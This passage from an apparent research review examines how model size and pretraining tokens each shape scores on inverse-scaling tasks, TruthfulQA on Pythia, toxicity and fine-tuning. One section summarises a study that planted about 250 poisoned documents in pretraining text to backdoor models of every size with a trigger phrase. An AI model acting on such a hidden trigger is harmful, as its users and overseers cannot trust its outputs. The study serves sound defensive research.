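The paper counts six of the eleven tasks as U-shaped. It hypothesizes that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as answering a NeQA question as if the "not" were missing. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the real task. The paper calls this hypothesis speculative and doesn't test it.

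McKenzie and colleagues count seven tasks on which PaLM starts to improve, which matches the six U-shaped ones plus Repetitive Algebra. They add that the larger PaLM models still score below the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, and they note elsewhere that the same is true of Modus Tollens. Of the six, then, only Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect finish above where they started. On NeQA, the smallest and largest models differ by 3.7 points on 300 questions, which could be noise, but the 17-point fall between 8 and 62 billion parameters is much too large to be noise.

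The Modus Tollens scores need extra caution because the correct answer to every example is "Yes". A model that always answers "Yes" scores 100%, and one that always answers "No" scores zero. McKenzie and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains why scores are usually close to 0% or 100%. The smallest PaLM model's perfect score is therefore not evidence that it can reason.

The three larger PaLM models trained on 780 billion tokens each, so their compute is proportional to their parameter count. The 1-billion-parameter model, which Google added for this study, trained on 40 billion. The first step in the table, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, therefore multiplies tokens by almost 20 and compute by more than 150. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* includes plots against both parameters and compute, and this step takes up much more of the compute plot than of the parameter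 plot.

The step from 1 to 8 billion parameters produces much of the U shape. On Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, the entire decline occurs in this step, as does most of the decline on Memo Trap. Without the 1-billion-parameter model, performance on the first three tasks improves steadily with size. NeQA and Sig Figs keep their U shape among the three models trained on the same number of tokens, and Memo Trap keeps a shallow one.

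The average over the ten accuracy tasks follows the same pattern. It is 52.7% at 1 billion parameters, then 36.5%, 40.3% and 55.9% at the three larger sizes, so it rises with size among the models trained on the same number of tokens. Modus Tollens accounts for 10 of the 16 points lost between the first two sizes. Without that task, the averages are 47.5%, 40.5%, 38.4% and 53.6%, which fall slightly between 8 and 62 billion parameters.

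The declines in the first step could come from either parameters or tokens. Tokens may be the cause on Hindsight Neglect, because accuracy fell with more training at every size in the Anthropic checkpoints. A 1-billion-parameter PaLM model trained on 780 billion tokens would separate the two effects, but the study didn't include one.

The recovery is easier to attribute. The PaLM models from 8 to 540 billion parameters were all trained on 780 billion tokens from Google's corpus, so extra text can't have caused the improvement. With that corpus and number of tokens, a larger network was enough to improve the results. Tokens per parameter fell from 98 to 1.4 over the same range, so PaLM improved on several tasks while becoming severely undertrained by the 2022 standard.

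The same may not hold at other token budgets. Gopher covers a similar range, from 7 to 280 billion parameters at about 300 billion tokens. It shows strong inverse scaling on Hindsight Neglect, while PaLM goes from 20.0% to 88.3%. PaLM's extra training tokens may change the direction of the size trend, which would be an interaction of the kind described earlier. But the two families also differ in training text, and PaLM's largest model is almost twice the size of Gopher's, so the comparison can't show whether the extra tokens are responsible.

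The trends also depend on the prompt. Adding one solved example made the trends on the four inverse-scaling tasks U-shaped or flat. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on NeQA rose from 52.7% at 8 billion parameters to 89.0% at 540 billion, whereas with the original prompt it fell from 46.3% to 40.0%. The smallest model did badly on some tasks with these reasoning prompts, scoring 4.5% on Memo Trap. The study attributes this to the limited capacity of small models, but that model was also trained on about a twentieth as much text as the larger ones.

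McKenzie and colleagues later received results for GPT-4 on five tasks. It did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression, and scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also solved Hindsight Neglect. McKenzie and colleagues had no compute figure for GPT-4, so they drew its scores as markers beside the plots.

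## Pythia: truthfulness by size and by training tokens

The GPT-3 models tested on TruthfulQA were all fully trained, on the same number of tokens. A crossed design, which varies both model size and training tokens, needs checkpoints from models of several sizes, and few researchers outside the large companies had access to such checkpoints until 2023. The research group EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of open models, to fill that gap. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, and the team published 154 checkpoints of each.

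Scoring the eight sizes at eight token counts, for example, gives 64 combinations, enough to estimate b, c and the interaction e. The models also see the training data in the same order, so at any given checkpoint all eight have processed exactly the same text, and a difference between them can't come from the text.

Unlike GPT-3's developers, Biderman and colleagues also used the same batch size for every model, about 2 million tokens, and therefore the same 143,000 updates. They retrained the whole family once to remove small inconsistencies in batch size and learning-rate decay. The peak learning rate still falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, so b includes any effect of that difference.

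The table here lists compute as 6ND. The last column gives the checkpoint closest to 20 tokens per parameter among those that Michaelov and Bergen later scored.

| Parameters | Compute at the end (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter at the end | Scored checkpoint nearest 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4,300 | none close |
| 160 million | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 1,900 | 4 billion tokens |
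| 410 million | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 730 | 8 billion |
| 1 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 300 | 16 billion |
| 1.4 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 210 | 32 billion |
| 2.8 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 110 | 64 billion |
| 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 43 | 128 billion |
| 12 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 25 | 256 billion |

No finished Pythia model is undertrained by the 2022 estimate, unlike the largest GPT-3 model. The checkpoints in the last column also form a rough compute-optimal sweep, in which training tokens increase as parameters increase from 160 million to 12 billion, so the Pythia family contains both designs.

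### Sixty-four scores per task

Michaelov and Bergen asked whether models get worse with more training at tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested each Pythia model after 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 300 billion training tokens on the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and the ten Inverse Scaling Prize tasks scored by accuracy. The tests took just under 42 hours on one graphics processor, whereas training one copy of the Pythia family had taken about 136,000 processor-hours.

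In MC1, the first version of TruthfulQA, one answer is true and the model has to give it a higher probability than any of the false ones. In MC2, several answers may be true, and the model has to give the true answers more total probability than the false ones.

For each task, Michaelov and Bergen fitted a linear regression of accuracy on log parameters, log tokens and their interaction, after standardising all the variables. The table gives the t-value of each term, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A negative value means lower accuracy, and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to arise by chance if the 64 scores are independent.

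| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Interaction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA-MC2 | −24.7 | −23.9 | −12.0 | 96% |
| TruthfulQA-MC1 | −10.9 | −11.5 | −3.0 | 81% |
| Memo Trap | −10.1 | −11.3 | −9.7 | 84% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.2 | −9.6 | −6.4 | 70% |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.2 | −4.7 | −2.9 | 44% |
| Resisting Correction | +5.1 | +5.6 | −1.9 | 51% |
| NeQA | +0.8 | −0.1 | +2.5 | 10% |

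On the other five tasks, no term was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The last column is calculated from the t-values. This works because every size appears at every token count, so the three standardised terms are uncorrelated. For the same reason, the t-values within a row are proportional to the effects, so they can be used to see how the size trend changes with the token budget. These calculations assume that the interaction term is the product of the two standardised variables.

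On MC2, larger models score lower, and longer training lowers scores, especially for larger models. At the middle of the grid, a tenfold increase in tokens lowers the fitted score about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters, so compute is a reasonable axis there. But the fitted decline with size is about seven times as steep at 300 billion tokens as at 4 billion, and a sweep at 4 billion tokens would have found almost no size trend in the same family.

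The fitted equation also predicts the result of a compute-optimal sweep. The score falls about a quarter more from the 160-million-parameter model at 4 billion tokens to the 12-billion-parameter model at 256 billion than it does between the same two sizes when both have finished training. For this metric and range, the fixed-token design showed the correct direction but somewhat understated the decline.

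The other tasks show how little of this carries over from one metric to another.

On Memo Trap, where the model has to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, the interaction between model size and training tokens is nearly as strong as the two main effects. In the fitted equation, larger models do slightly better than smaller ones until about 9 billion tokens, and worse after that. Longer training helps the smallest models and hurts the largest. McKenzie and colleagues saw the same pattern in the small Anthropic models, which were trained on different text.

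By contrast, accuracy on Resisting Correction rises with both parameters and tokens, although the contest chose the task because larger models did worse on it. Only the 12-billion-parameter model loses accuracy late in training, and a straight-line regression can't represent a drop in one model. Part of the disagreement with the contest may come from when the measurements begin. In the Anthropic models, accuracy fell early in training and jumped up again at around 1 billion tokens, but the first Pythia score was taken at 4 billion.

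Size and training tokens have little effect on Pythia's accuracy on NeQA, the multiple-choice test with an added "not". Their interaction is positive but only just significant, and the three terms together explain a tenth of the variance. McKenzie and colleagues reported that accuracy on this task fell with training at every size of the Anthropic models, whereas Michaelov and Bergen describe the same results as a decline only at 13 and 52 billion parameters. If Michaelov and Bergen are right, Pythia's largest model is just below the sizes where the decline begins. Otherwise the two families differ, perhaps because of their training text.

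### Eight runs, not sixty-four

The regression treats its 64 scores as independent, but they come from eight training runs. A run that scores unusually high on truthfulness at 64 billion tokens will probably also do so at 128 billion. The standard errors are therefore too small and the t-values too large.

In roughly the worst case, everything the regression misses about a run is common to all eight of its checkpoints. The standard error of the size effect would then be √8, or about 2.8, times as large, and with eight runs the 5% threshold for t would be about 2.4 instead of 2.0. The t-statistic for size on MC2 would shrink from −24.7 to −8.7, which is still clearly significant. MC1 and Memo Trap would also remain significant, at −3.9 and −3.6, but Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression would not.

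The same limit applies to the interaction if the runs differ by chance in how fast they lose accuracy. In that case, only MC2 (−4.2) and Memo Trap (−3.4) stay beyond the threshold. Michaelov and Bergen reported that on five tasks, larger models lose more accuracy as training continues. The evidence is strong on two of these tasks and suggestive on the other three. A sounder analysis would fit a slope over tokens for each run and test whether the eight slopes vary with size.

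A separate weakness is that each size had only one run. Michaelov and Bergen acknowledged that some models might therefore have quirks that another model of the same size would not share. Biderman and colleagues had decided against repeated runs because 25 per size would have cost around $10 million. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, later trained nine more runs at each of five small sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the composition of the batches.

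Average accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters with sudden spikes in their loss. Answers to individual questions were much less stable, with only moderate agreement between two runs of the same size. The stability of the averages is reassuring about scores that average over hundreds of questions, such as TruthfulQA's, though van der Wal and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA. It doesn't help with the largest models, where the interaction is strongest and a single odd run would distort the results most. The late drop of the 12-billion-parameter model on Resisting Correction could be a similar outlier.

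The same study found that the small models often lost accuracy on ordinary tests too, between roughly 20 and 210 billion tokens. Some decline late in training is therefore normal for small Pythia models and is not evidence about their truthfulness. This pattern probably does not explain the MC2 results, where the fitted decline is smallest in the smallest models.

### What the token effect includes

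The caution about checkpoints also applies to Pythia, because each run follows a single learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is still about 60% of its peak at 128 billion tokens and falls to 10% by the end, so the measured effect of tokens includes the effect of the changing learning rate. A checkpoint partway through a run has learned its training text less well than a model whose schedule ended at that token count. If truthfulness falls as a model learns its training text better, these checkpoints would score too high, and the decline towards the end of training would look steeper than it should.

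The choice of tasks affects the parameter and token effects differently. All twelve tasks were already known to get worse with size, so a negative b was likely, although seven of them showed no significant decline with size in Pythia. For the ten contest tasks, selection for a negative c was probably weaker, though not absent. Participants had to submit results across GPT-3 models, which were all trained on the same number of tokens. The organisers then also ran the tasks on checkpoints of the Anthropic models and on private families, including Chinchilla, whose largest model was trained on more tokens than the smaller ones. The token effects are therefore probably less biased than the parameter effects. These tasks still don't show how often an alignment metric chosen without regard to scaling would get worse with training.

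It is also unclear what the MC2 figures measure. Michaelov and Bergen describe a right-or-wrong score for each question, whereas *LoFiT* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, describes the standard MC2 metric as the share of probability on the true answers, averaged over questions. If that share falls from 51% to 49% on a question, the model's score for it drops from 1 to 0 under the first rule but only from 0.51 to 0.49 under the second. Trends should usually have the same direction under both rules, but their steepness could differ.

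### Chinchilla's opposite result

Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times the tokens, scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA against Gopher's 29.5%, with no worked examples in the prompt. Hoffmann and colleagues called this a stark contrast with the findings of Lin and colleagues, and suggested that modelling the pretraining data better can by itself improve truthfulness. Longer training also made the Pythia models better at modelling their data, but it made their answers less truthful.

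Chinchilla's 14-point gain over Gopher looks too large to be explained by its smaller size, though larger models may be less truthful. A fourfold cut in parameters would produce that gain only if b were about −23 points per tenfold increase in parameters, or steeper if the extra tokens did harm. In the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which trained on the same corpus as Pythia, Lin and colleagues found a 12% drop on the multiple-choice task between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, or about 7% per tenfold increase. The Pythia regression doesn't predict a gain either. Its main effects nearly cancel for a change like the one from Gopher to Chinchilla, and its interaction lowers the predicted score. Extrapolating so far beyond 12 billion parameters is unreliable, but nothing in the fit suggests a large improvement.

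Something else must differ. Some of the candidates could explain why Chinchilla beat Gopher, and others only why DeepMind's results disagree with Pythia's.

Chinchilla used about 27 times the compute of the largest Pythia model. Truthfulness might fall with training up to some point and then recover, as performance on several prize tasks did in PaLM. For MC2, the reversal would come somewhere beyond the Pythia grid. Within the grid, a straight-line model with an interaction explains 96% of the variance, so there is little sign of a reversal there. Nobody has tested the idea directly, which would require a Pythia-like family with much larger models and more training tokens.

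Michaelov and Bergen score each answer by its probability, without showing the model the alternatives, and a popular misconception is often a very probable sentence. DeepMind put the answer choices in the prompt, a format from its Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021). This makes TruthfulQA more like an exam, and Chinchilla also beat Gopher on MMLU and most other tests of knowledge. Both DeepMind models were tested in the same format, so the format alone can't explain the 14-point gap between them. But it could determine whether better learning shows up as more knowledge or as a stronger tendency towards common errors.

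Kadavath and colleagues found no decline with their lettered version of the test, which gives this explanation some support, but their models were also trained on more tokens than Anthropic's earlier ones.

Worked examples in the prompt raised the scores of both DeepMind models, but the 14-point gap between them was present without the examples. Lin and colleagues showed that changing the prompt can move the largest GPT-3 model's score by far more than 14 points, so the effect of size or training tokens might still depend on the prompt's wording. Researchers have not varied the prompt across the Pythia grid.

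For Chinchilla, DeepMind changed the optimiser, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the proportions of the sources in the training corpus. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the new optimiser lowered the loss and improved performance on downstream tasks. However, they had only two comparable large runs, so they could not separate the effects of any of these changes from the effect of changing the number of training tokens. A corpus with proportionally more reference material and less forum text, for example, might make a model more truthful at any size.

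A model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had the test questions in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues warned about this leakage for their language-modelling benchmarks but considered it less of a concern for question answering. TruthfulQA appeared only in September 2021, six months before the Chinchilla paper, which left little time for its questions to enter the corpus. Articles that debunk the same misconceptions are much older, but a truthfulness test should reward learning from those.

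Scoring and scale are the most plausible explanations, and they may work together. Small models often can't use a list of lettered options and pick more or less at random, so a multiple-choice format may measure knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model but not in a 70-million-parameter one. The scoring explanation is the easiest to test because it requires no new training, only re-evaluating the 64 Pythia checkpoints with the answer choices in the prompt. If the decline with tokens disappears in the larger models, the format accounts for most of the conflict. If accuracy still falls, the remaining candidates are scale and the differences between Gopher's training and Chinchilla's.

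## Three experiments that set size and tokens separately

Pythia's checkpoints mix the effect of tokens with that of the learning rate. Training a separate model for every combination of size and token count avoids this but takes much more compute. The groups that have done this mostly measured something other than truthfulness or toxicity. Their results still show how a size trend can mislead, and one group suggests replacing size with pretraining loss.

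### Equal loss, equal scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed and gave each run a learning-rate schedule that ended at that run's token count. Tokens per parameter ranged from 5.5 to about 1,700. They tested every model on 12 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, including factual questions, reading comprehension, exams and math word problems.

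On each task, the scores fell largely on a single curve when plotted against loss, whatever the models' size or token count. The refitted loss formula from the 2022 work predicts nearly the same loss, and so similar scores, for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 67 billion, although the first run took 2.5 times the compute. The match is approximate because the formula's constants come from another corpus.

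On four of the 12 tasks (MMLU, a Chinese exam set and two versions of a math test), all 28 models scored close to chance, so their agreement there is weak evidence. For those tasks the claim depends on three longer runs, of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Du and colleagues scored these models about every 43 billion tokens. All three stayed at chance on the four tasks until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. When scores were plotted against compute instead of loss, the three models' curves separated on most tasks.

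The pattern also held for Meta's LLaMA models and for Pythia, on six ordinary benchmarks each. The one exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model early in training, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss. Du and colleagues suspected that smoothing in the published plots caused this.

### Would truthfulness and toxicity follow loss?

None of the 12 tasks is an alignment metric. But the idea makes a prediction that can be checked on one. If a score y depends only on the loss L, so that y = f(L), then the size and token effects are

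b = f′(L) · ∂L/∂log N

c = f′(L) · ∂L/∂log D

The unknown function f cancels when one is divided by the other, and the loss formula supplies the rest:

b/c = (αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β)

Every quantity on the right is positive, so b and c must have the same sign. A metric that follows loss therefore could not produce the invented example, where b = +2 and c = −3. At the compute-optimal split, b and c are equal, because equality was the condition for that split.

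The TruthfulQA results in Pythia roughly pass this test. Near the middle of the grid, the formula predicts a size effect about 1.2 times the token effect, and the MC2 regression gives a ratio of about 0.9. The size and token effects are both negative, so the curve would show truthfulness falling as loss falls.

On Redefine and Memo Trap, two tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, small Anthropic models improved with training, while larger ones improved and then got worse. Loss alone may also explain these results, since a single curve on which accuracy rises and then falls as loss drops would produce both patterns. Pattern Match Suppression, another task from the prize, is a counterexample. Accuracy on it dropped at about the same token count in models of very different sizes, whose losses at that point almost certainly differed a great deal.

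Another, more general reason for doubt is that pretraining loss averages over all the text in the corpus, while the probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt depends on something narrower, as Du and colleagues point out. In TruthfulQA, better learning can raise the probability of both a popular misconception and its correction. The score depends on which rises more, and the average loss doesn't determine that.

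Toxicity provides another check. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the toxicity of text generated without a prompt barely changed between Gopher and Chinchilla, while loss fell. This is only weak evidence against loss as the axis, because if toxicity followed loss, the difference between the two models should have been almost too small to see. The predicted fall in loss between them is only 0.03 with the refitted constants and 0.05 with the original ones. Between the smallest and largest Anthropic models it is over 0.9, and Askell and colleagues saw toxicity rise with size across that range.

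The two models differ widely in both parameters and tokens, so the result is harder to explain with either alone. But toxicity may have levelled off. A model writing without a prompt imitates its corpus, so as it learns the corpus better, its rate of toxic text should approach the corpus's rate and stay there. Askell and colleagues also ran a different test, in which their models continued sentence openings.

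Earlier studies disagree about how toxicity relates to model size. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual toxicity test, hypothesises that size may matter only within a model family, and found no conclusive size effect among safety-trained models. Loss is also hard to compare across families, because its value depends on the tokenizer and the corpus. Du and colleagues warn that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest scoring all models on one public text collection with a correction for vocabulary size. Without that, loss could replace size on a plot of one family, but not on a plot that combines GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM.

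### When size and tokens rise together

After 2022, a natural response to the fixed-token problem was to train every model on 20 tokens per parameter. This removes the undertraining in the largest models but confounds size with tokens, because the two now rise together and the sweep measures only b + c. A flat trend is especially easy to misread, since the size and token effects may have cancelled out.

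Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied an attack in which someone plants documents in the pretraining text so that the model writes gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. A larger model in a compute-optimal sweep trains on more clean text, which might dilute the planted documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which might make them easier to attack, so the two effects could cancel.

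Four model sizes were trained at about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were then trained again on half and double that number of tokens. The table gives the token counts calculated from these ratios.

| Parameters | Half | Compute-optimal | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 12 billion | 24 billion |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 40 billion | 80 billion |
| 7 billion | not run | 140 billion | not run |
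| 13 billion | not run | 260 billion | not run |

Souly and colleagues trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents and three random seeds, for 72 models in all. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and measures how unpredictable the text is.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus.

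The diagonal of the grid, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, shows only that b + c is close to zero. In the extra runs, success also changed little when the same model trained on four times as many tokens, so c is close to zero, and b must be too. The grid includes two models of different sizes that trained on nearly the same number of tokens. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, double its optimum, and the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion, half its optimum.

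This separation is direct only for the two small sizes and over a fourfold range of tokens, while the main sweep covers a roughly 22-fold range. Souly and colleagues also tested a larger model by resuming training of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from three checkpoints, at roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens. They used the same low learning rate each time, which removes the usual objection to comparing checkpoints. They planted a different behaviour, and it took hold after about four poisoned batches at all three checkpoints. However, the poisoned documents were concentrated late in training, whereas in the main experiment they were spread throughout.

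Souly and colleagues allow for a small size effect. Earlier work had found larger models more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data, and they note that their results are consistent with this if extra clean text weakens the attack slightly. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning depends on training progress as well as model size. Its experiments measured how the damage scales with the amount of poison, so they don't directly contradict the near-constant count, but they make it risky to assume that c is zero at every stage of training.

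An earlier poisoning study, which Souly and colleagues cite as Zhang et al. (2024), had a different form of the older confound. It trained models of every size on the same number of tokens and poisoned 0.1% of them. Every model therefore had the same number of poisoned tokens in its training data, so comparing sizes could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

Full grids of model size and token count remain rare because training large models on many tokens takes so much compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) trains models on a quarter to four times the compute-optimal token count, but covers only part of that range for its larger models. *Skaling* (2026), a study of pretraining loss, has 125 runs across 14 sizes, with up to 16 token budgets per size. Its largest model, with 4.9 billion parameters, has only one token budget.

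### More tokens, then worse after fine-tuning

Extra tokens helped or did little in the first two experiments, but they hurt in one case that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

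Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning on Anthropic's human-preference data, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, an automated test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

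Both versions have the same parameter count, so size can't be responsible. This is a negative c, which a sweep that trains every model on 3 trillion tokens would never reveal.

The same tokens improved the base model and harmed the fine-tuned one, so pretraining loss would have been a poor guide to performance after fine-tuning here as well. Du and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, and their finding may not hold for fine-tuned models.

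A small amount of damage can outweigh the gain partly because the gain is small this far into training. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens reached 94% of the benchmark performance of a version trained on 4 trillion.

Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion pretraining tokens. In the notation of the first section, this is an interaction between size and tokens. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion model's lead over the 1-billion model would grow between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, partly because the smaller model gets worse. The larger model may also decline at a higher token count, since at 3 trillion it has only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the 1-billion model.

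The OLMo checkpoints come from a single run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues removed this confound in a smaller experiment. They pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and every schedule ended at a learning rate of zero. In the main results, for the 30-million-parameter model, longer pretraining made the model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so that both random noise and fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate raised its loss by more.

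The finished model ended up worse when fine-tuning changed the weights a lot, but often didn't when the changes were small. Even with the learning rate tuned for each task, the model's performance on its original web text eventually got worse on four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and its performance on the fine-tuning task itself eventually got worse on two.

The learning rate may matter in another way. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for dropping the usual decay, and its tests include 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links the problem to learning rates. Springer and colleagues used decay for all their small models, so their controlled runs can't rule out that a model trained for longer is fragile partly because of how its learning-rate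 schedule ends.

Overtraining may have affected the 2021–2022 results. The smallest GPT-3 model had 2,400 tokens per parameter, and several Anthropic models had at least as many. Springer and colleagues saw harm from overtraining at similar ratios, about 2,500 in a 1-billion-parameter model and somewhere below 4,300 in a 30-million-parameter one. Bai and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human feedback made small models worse and large ones better, and overtraining may have contributed to the harm in the small ones. But nobody has shown that the threshold depends on tokens per parameter, and testing this explanation would require small models pretrained on fewer tokens.

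Size can also affect fine-tuned models differently depending on the number of pretraining tokens, even without any overtraining. *EvoLM* (2025) pretrained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 10 to 320 billion tokens. After post-training (the fine-tuning stages that follow pretraining), the 1-billion-parameter model was slightly better than the 4-billion one when both had been pretrained on 80 billion tokens. With enough pretraining tokens, the larger model was clearly better.

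### Truthfulness by size and tokens in 2026

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the Pythia experiment. It tests OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion, at several pretraining token counts. Apertus alternated between truth and "truthiness", or merely sounding true, while its performance on common datasets stayed stable.

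If truthfulness swings during a run, a finished model's score depends partly on when training stopped, and a size trend built from two or four finished models has too few to average this out. Similar swings occur in other model families and on other measures. A checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at 4.5 trillion tokens did consistently better across the study's tests of generalisation than one at 4.9 trillion. Stable scores on common datasets suggest that loss was changing smoothly at the time, so truthfulness in these models probably doesn't follow loss closely.

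*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measures the error of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, here to judge truth. Probe error fell as pretraining went on in both sizes of OLMo 3, and it fell with parameter count in other families. A tenfold increase in parameters reduced error by between about a tenth and about two thirds. Qwen1.5, an older family, had higher error than every other family at a similar size.

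Probe results improve with both more parameters and more tokens, as expected of a metric that follows loss. This doesn't conflict with Pythia's decline on TruthfulQA, because a model can contain information about what is true and still repeat a popular falsehood.

Some researchers instead run regressions on models that already exist. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did this for 41 open models on a test of whether a model can track another person's mistaken belief. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and training tokens had no significant effect. This is weaker evidence than a grid gives, because released models also differ in corpus, age and training method, and these differences can hide a token effect or imitate a size effect.

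For toxicity and sycophancy, researchers don't yet appear to have published even a small grid of sizes and token counts.
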